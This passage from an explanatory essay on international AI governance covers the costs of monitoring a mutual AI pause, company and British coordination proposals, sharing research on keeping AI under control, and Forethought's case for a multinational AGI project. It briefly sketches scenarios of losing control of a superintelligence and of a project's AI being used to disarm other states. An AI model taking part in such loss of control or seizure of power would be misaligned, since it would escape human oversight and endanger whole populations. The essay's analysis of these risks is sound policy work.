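Gan finds that such a pause becomes harder to enforce each month, even if both sides obey it, because both keep adding computers that would let them advance faster if they cheated. In the main example, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. The other side therefore needs better and more expensive monitoring to catch cheating in time. After about 19 months, the monitoring costs more than either country gains from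 the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, still well short of the five years in Plan A.

Countries that are closer in strength have less time to respond. A follower six months behind the leader but with equal computing power could catch up in 4.4 months. In the example, no agreement could then begin unless monitoring became cheaper. This weakens the case for two evenly matched rivals, who can restrain each other but may find it hardest to agree to stop. The timings depend on invented values for what each government gains and loses, so the trend is more informative than the exact number of months.

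To monitor a pause, governments need to know how far each other's AI projects have advanced. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this knowledge makes a race more dangerous, because a team that learns its rival is close can only respond by cutting safety. Under an agreement, a government can use the same information to check that its rival has stopped. Governments would be taking a risk if they opened their AI projects to each other before agreeing what to do with the information.

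In June 2026, Anthropic suggested "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause AI, loosely modelled on agreements about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. It said the leading companies would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed down. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that this was a genuine call to slow down. The company's later six-week delay suggests that it was willing to make some sacrifice, but the delay was far less than a global pause.

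Britain has proposed an agreement with less demanding aims than a pause between two powers, but one that could include many more states. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use of AI. But disclosing incidents doesn't stop a race, and a state that hides its most advanced project could sign without changing much.

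States can also cooperate without accepting any limits. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing research on how to keep AI under control, since no state benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. The United States similarly told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about permissive action links, which make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Some safety research would also make a rival's AI more useful, so governments may share less of it than they should.

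Some proposals go further and put the most advanced AI under one international project. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice even if nobody planned it. If its AI quickly became superintelligent and obeyed the project's board, the board could disarm other states and stop them from building their own. Forethought thinks this possibility strengthens the case for a project run by several democratic governments, because if one of them became authoritarian, the others could oppose it.

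Forethought opposes sharing control of advanced AI among all countries. It argues that this is unlikely to be feasible because the United States would have to give up a lot of power, and that including everyone might increase the risk of authoritarian rule. In a survey covering 24 countries, 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or the armed forces, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a shared AI project. Forethought also argues that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people matters far more than going from 100 million to eight billion.

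That comparison covers the variety of views in government but leaves out how the excluded states would react. China would have the same reasons to steal the models or attack the project as if the United States built AGI alone. Forethought recognises this danger and recommends giving outsiders large benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. Those assurances would face the same commitment problem as American promises of restraint.

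A global project that included China would remove the rivalry with China, but it would face many of the obstacles that defeated the Baruch Plan. If it succeeded, no independent state would be left to resist a bad decision or offer refuge from an oppressive government. An error in how the project trained its AI could affect everyone at once. The risk of lasting domination is therefore the strongest argument against a single world authority, as it is against a monopoly by one state.

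Forethought proposes making the arrangement temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a fixed number of years, as Intelsat, the satellite organisation, once had. Countries would also have fixed shares of the vote, so that none could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. But Intelsat could not force its members to stay or disarm those that left. A project with a decisive strategic advantage could do both, so the people in charge would have to be willing to give up power when the term ended. The agreement would be easier to enforce if several members insisted on holding their own copies of the models, with enough chips to run them, but each of those members could then leave and start a new race.
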